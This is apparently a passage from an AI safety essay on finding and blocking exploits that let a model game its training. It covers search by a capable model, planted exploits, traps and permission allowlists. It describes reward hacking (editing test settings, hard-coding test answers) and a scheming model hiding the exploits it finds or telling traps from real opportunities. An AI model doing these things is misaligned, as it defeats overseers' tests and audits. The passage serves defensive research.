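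Developers can ask a capable model to search for the exploits that planning would find. They could give it a copy of the folder, the scripts, a description of every safeguard and plenty of time to think. It should have more information about the safeguards than the deployed model is likely to have, in case secrets leak. Developers should run each plan in the copy, since many plans that look sound will fail. They should also search again after every fix, because the fix may have left a similar exploit open.

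If a model searches for exploits and finds none, there may be none to find, or the model may not be good enough to find them. Planting known exploits helps to distinguish these cases. If the model finds 15 of 20 planted exploits and 6 that nobody planted, the simplest estimate is that there were 8 unplanted exploits and that it missed 2. This assumes that the planted exploits are as hard to find as the others and that the model reports everything it finds, which a schemer would have a reason not to do. Using a different model for the search reduces this risk, although models from the same developer may share the problem.

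A model that finds an exploit when asked won't necessarily use it unasked, so developers also have to put the model in situations where the exploit is available and watch what it does. Carlsmith suggests making real opportunities hard to distinguish from traps, so that a schemer has to work harder to tell them apart. Developers can then add each exploit from the search to the audit's list and measure how often the policy in training produces it. If the search had found the four-step exploit, for example, the audits of saved versions could have caught its rise before training made it common.

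*Nearest unblocked strategy* recommends listing what an AI may do instead of what it may not. For the coding model, that could mean letting it write only to the solution file and running the tests on another machine. This blocks the four-step exploit, because the model can't edit the settings. The model can still hard-code the answers to any tests it has seen, so the grader also needs tests it hasn't seen. An agent that has to install software, edit many files and run its own experiments needs a much longer list of permissions, which makes it harder to check every combination.
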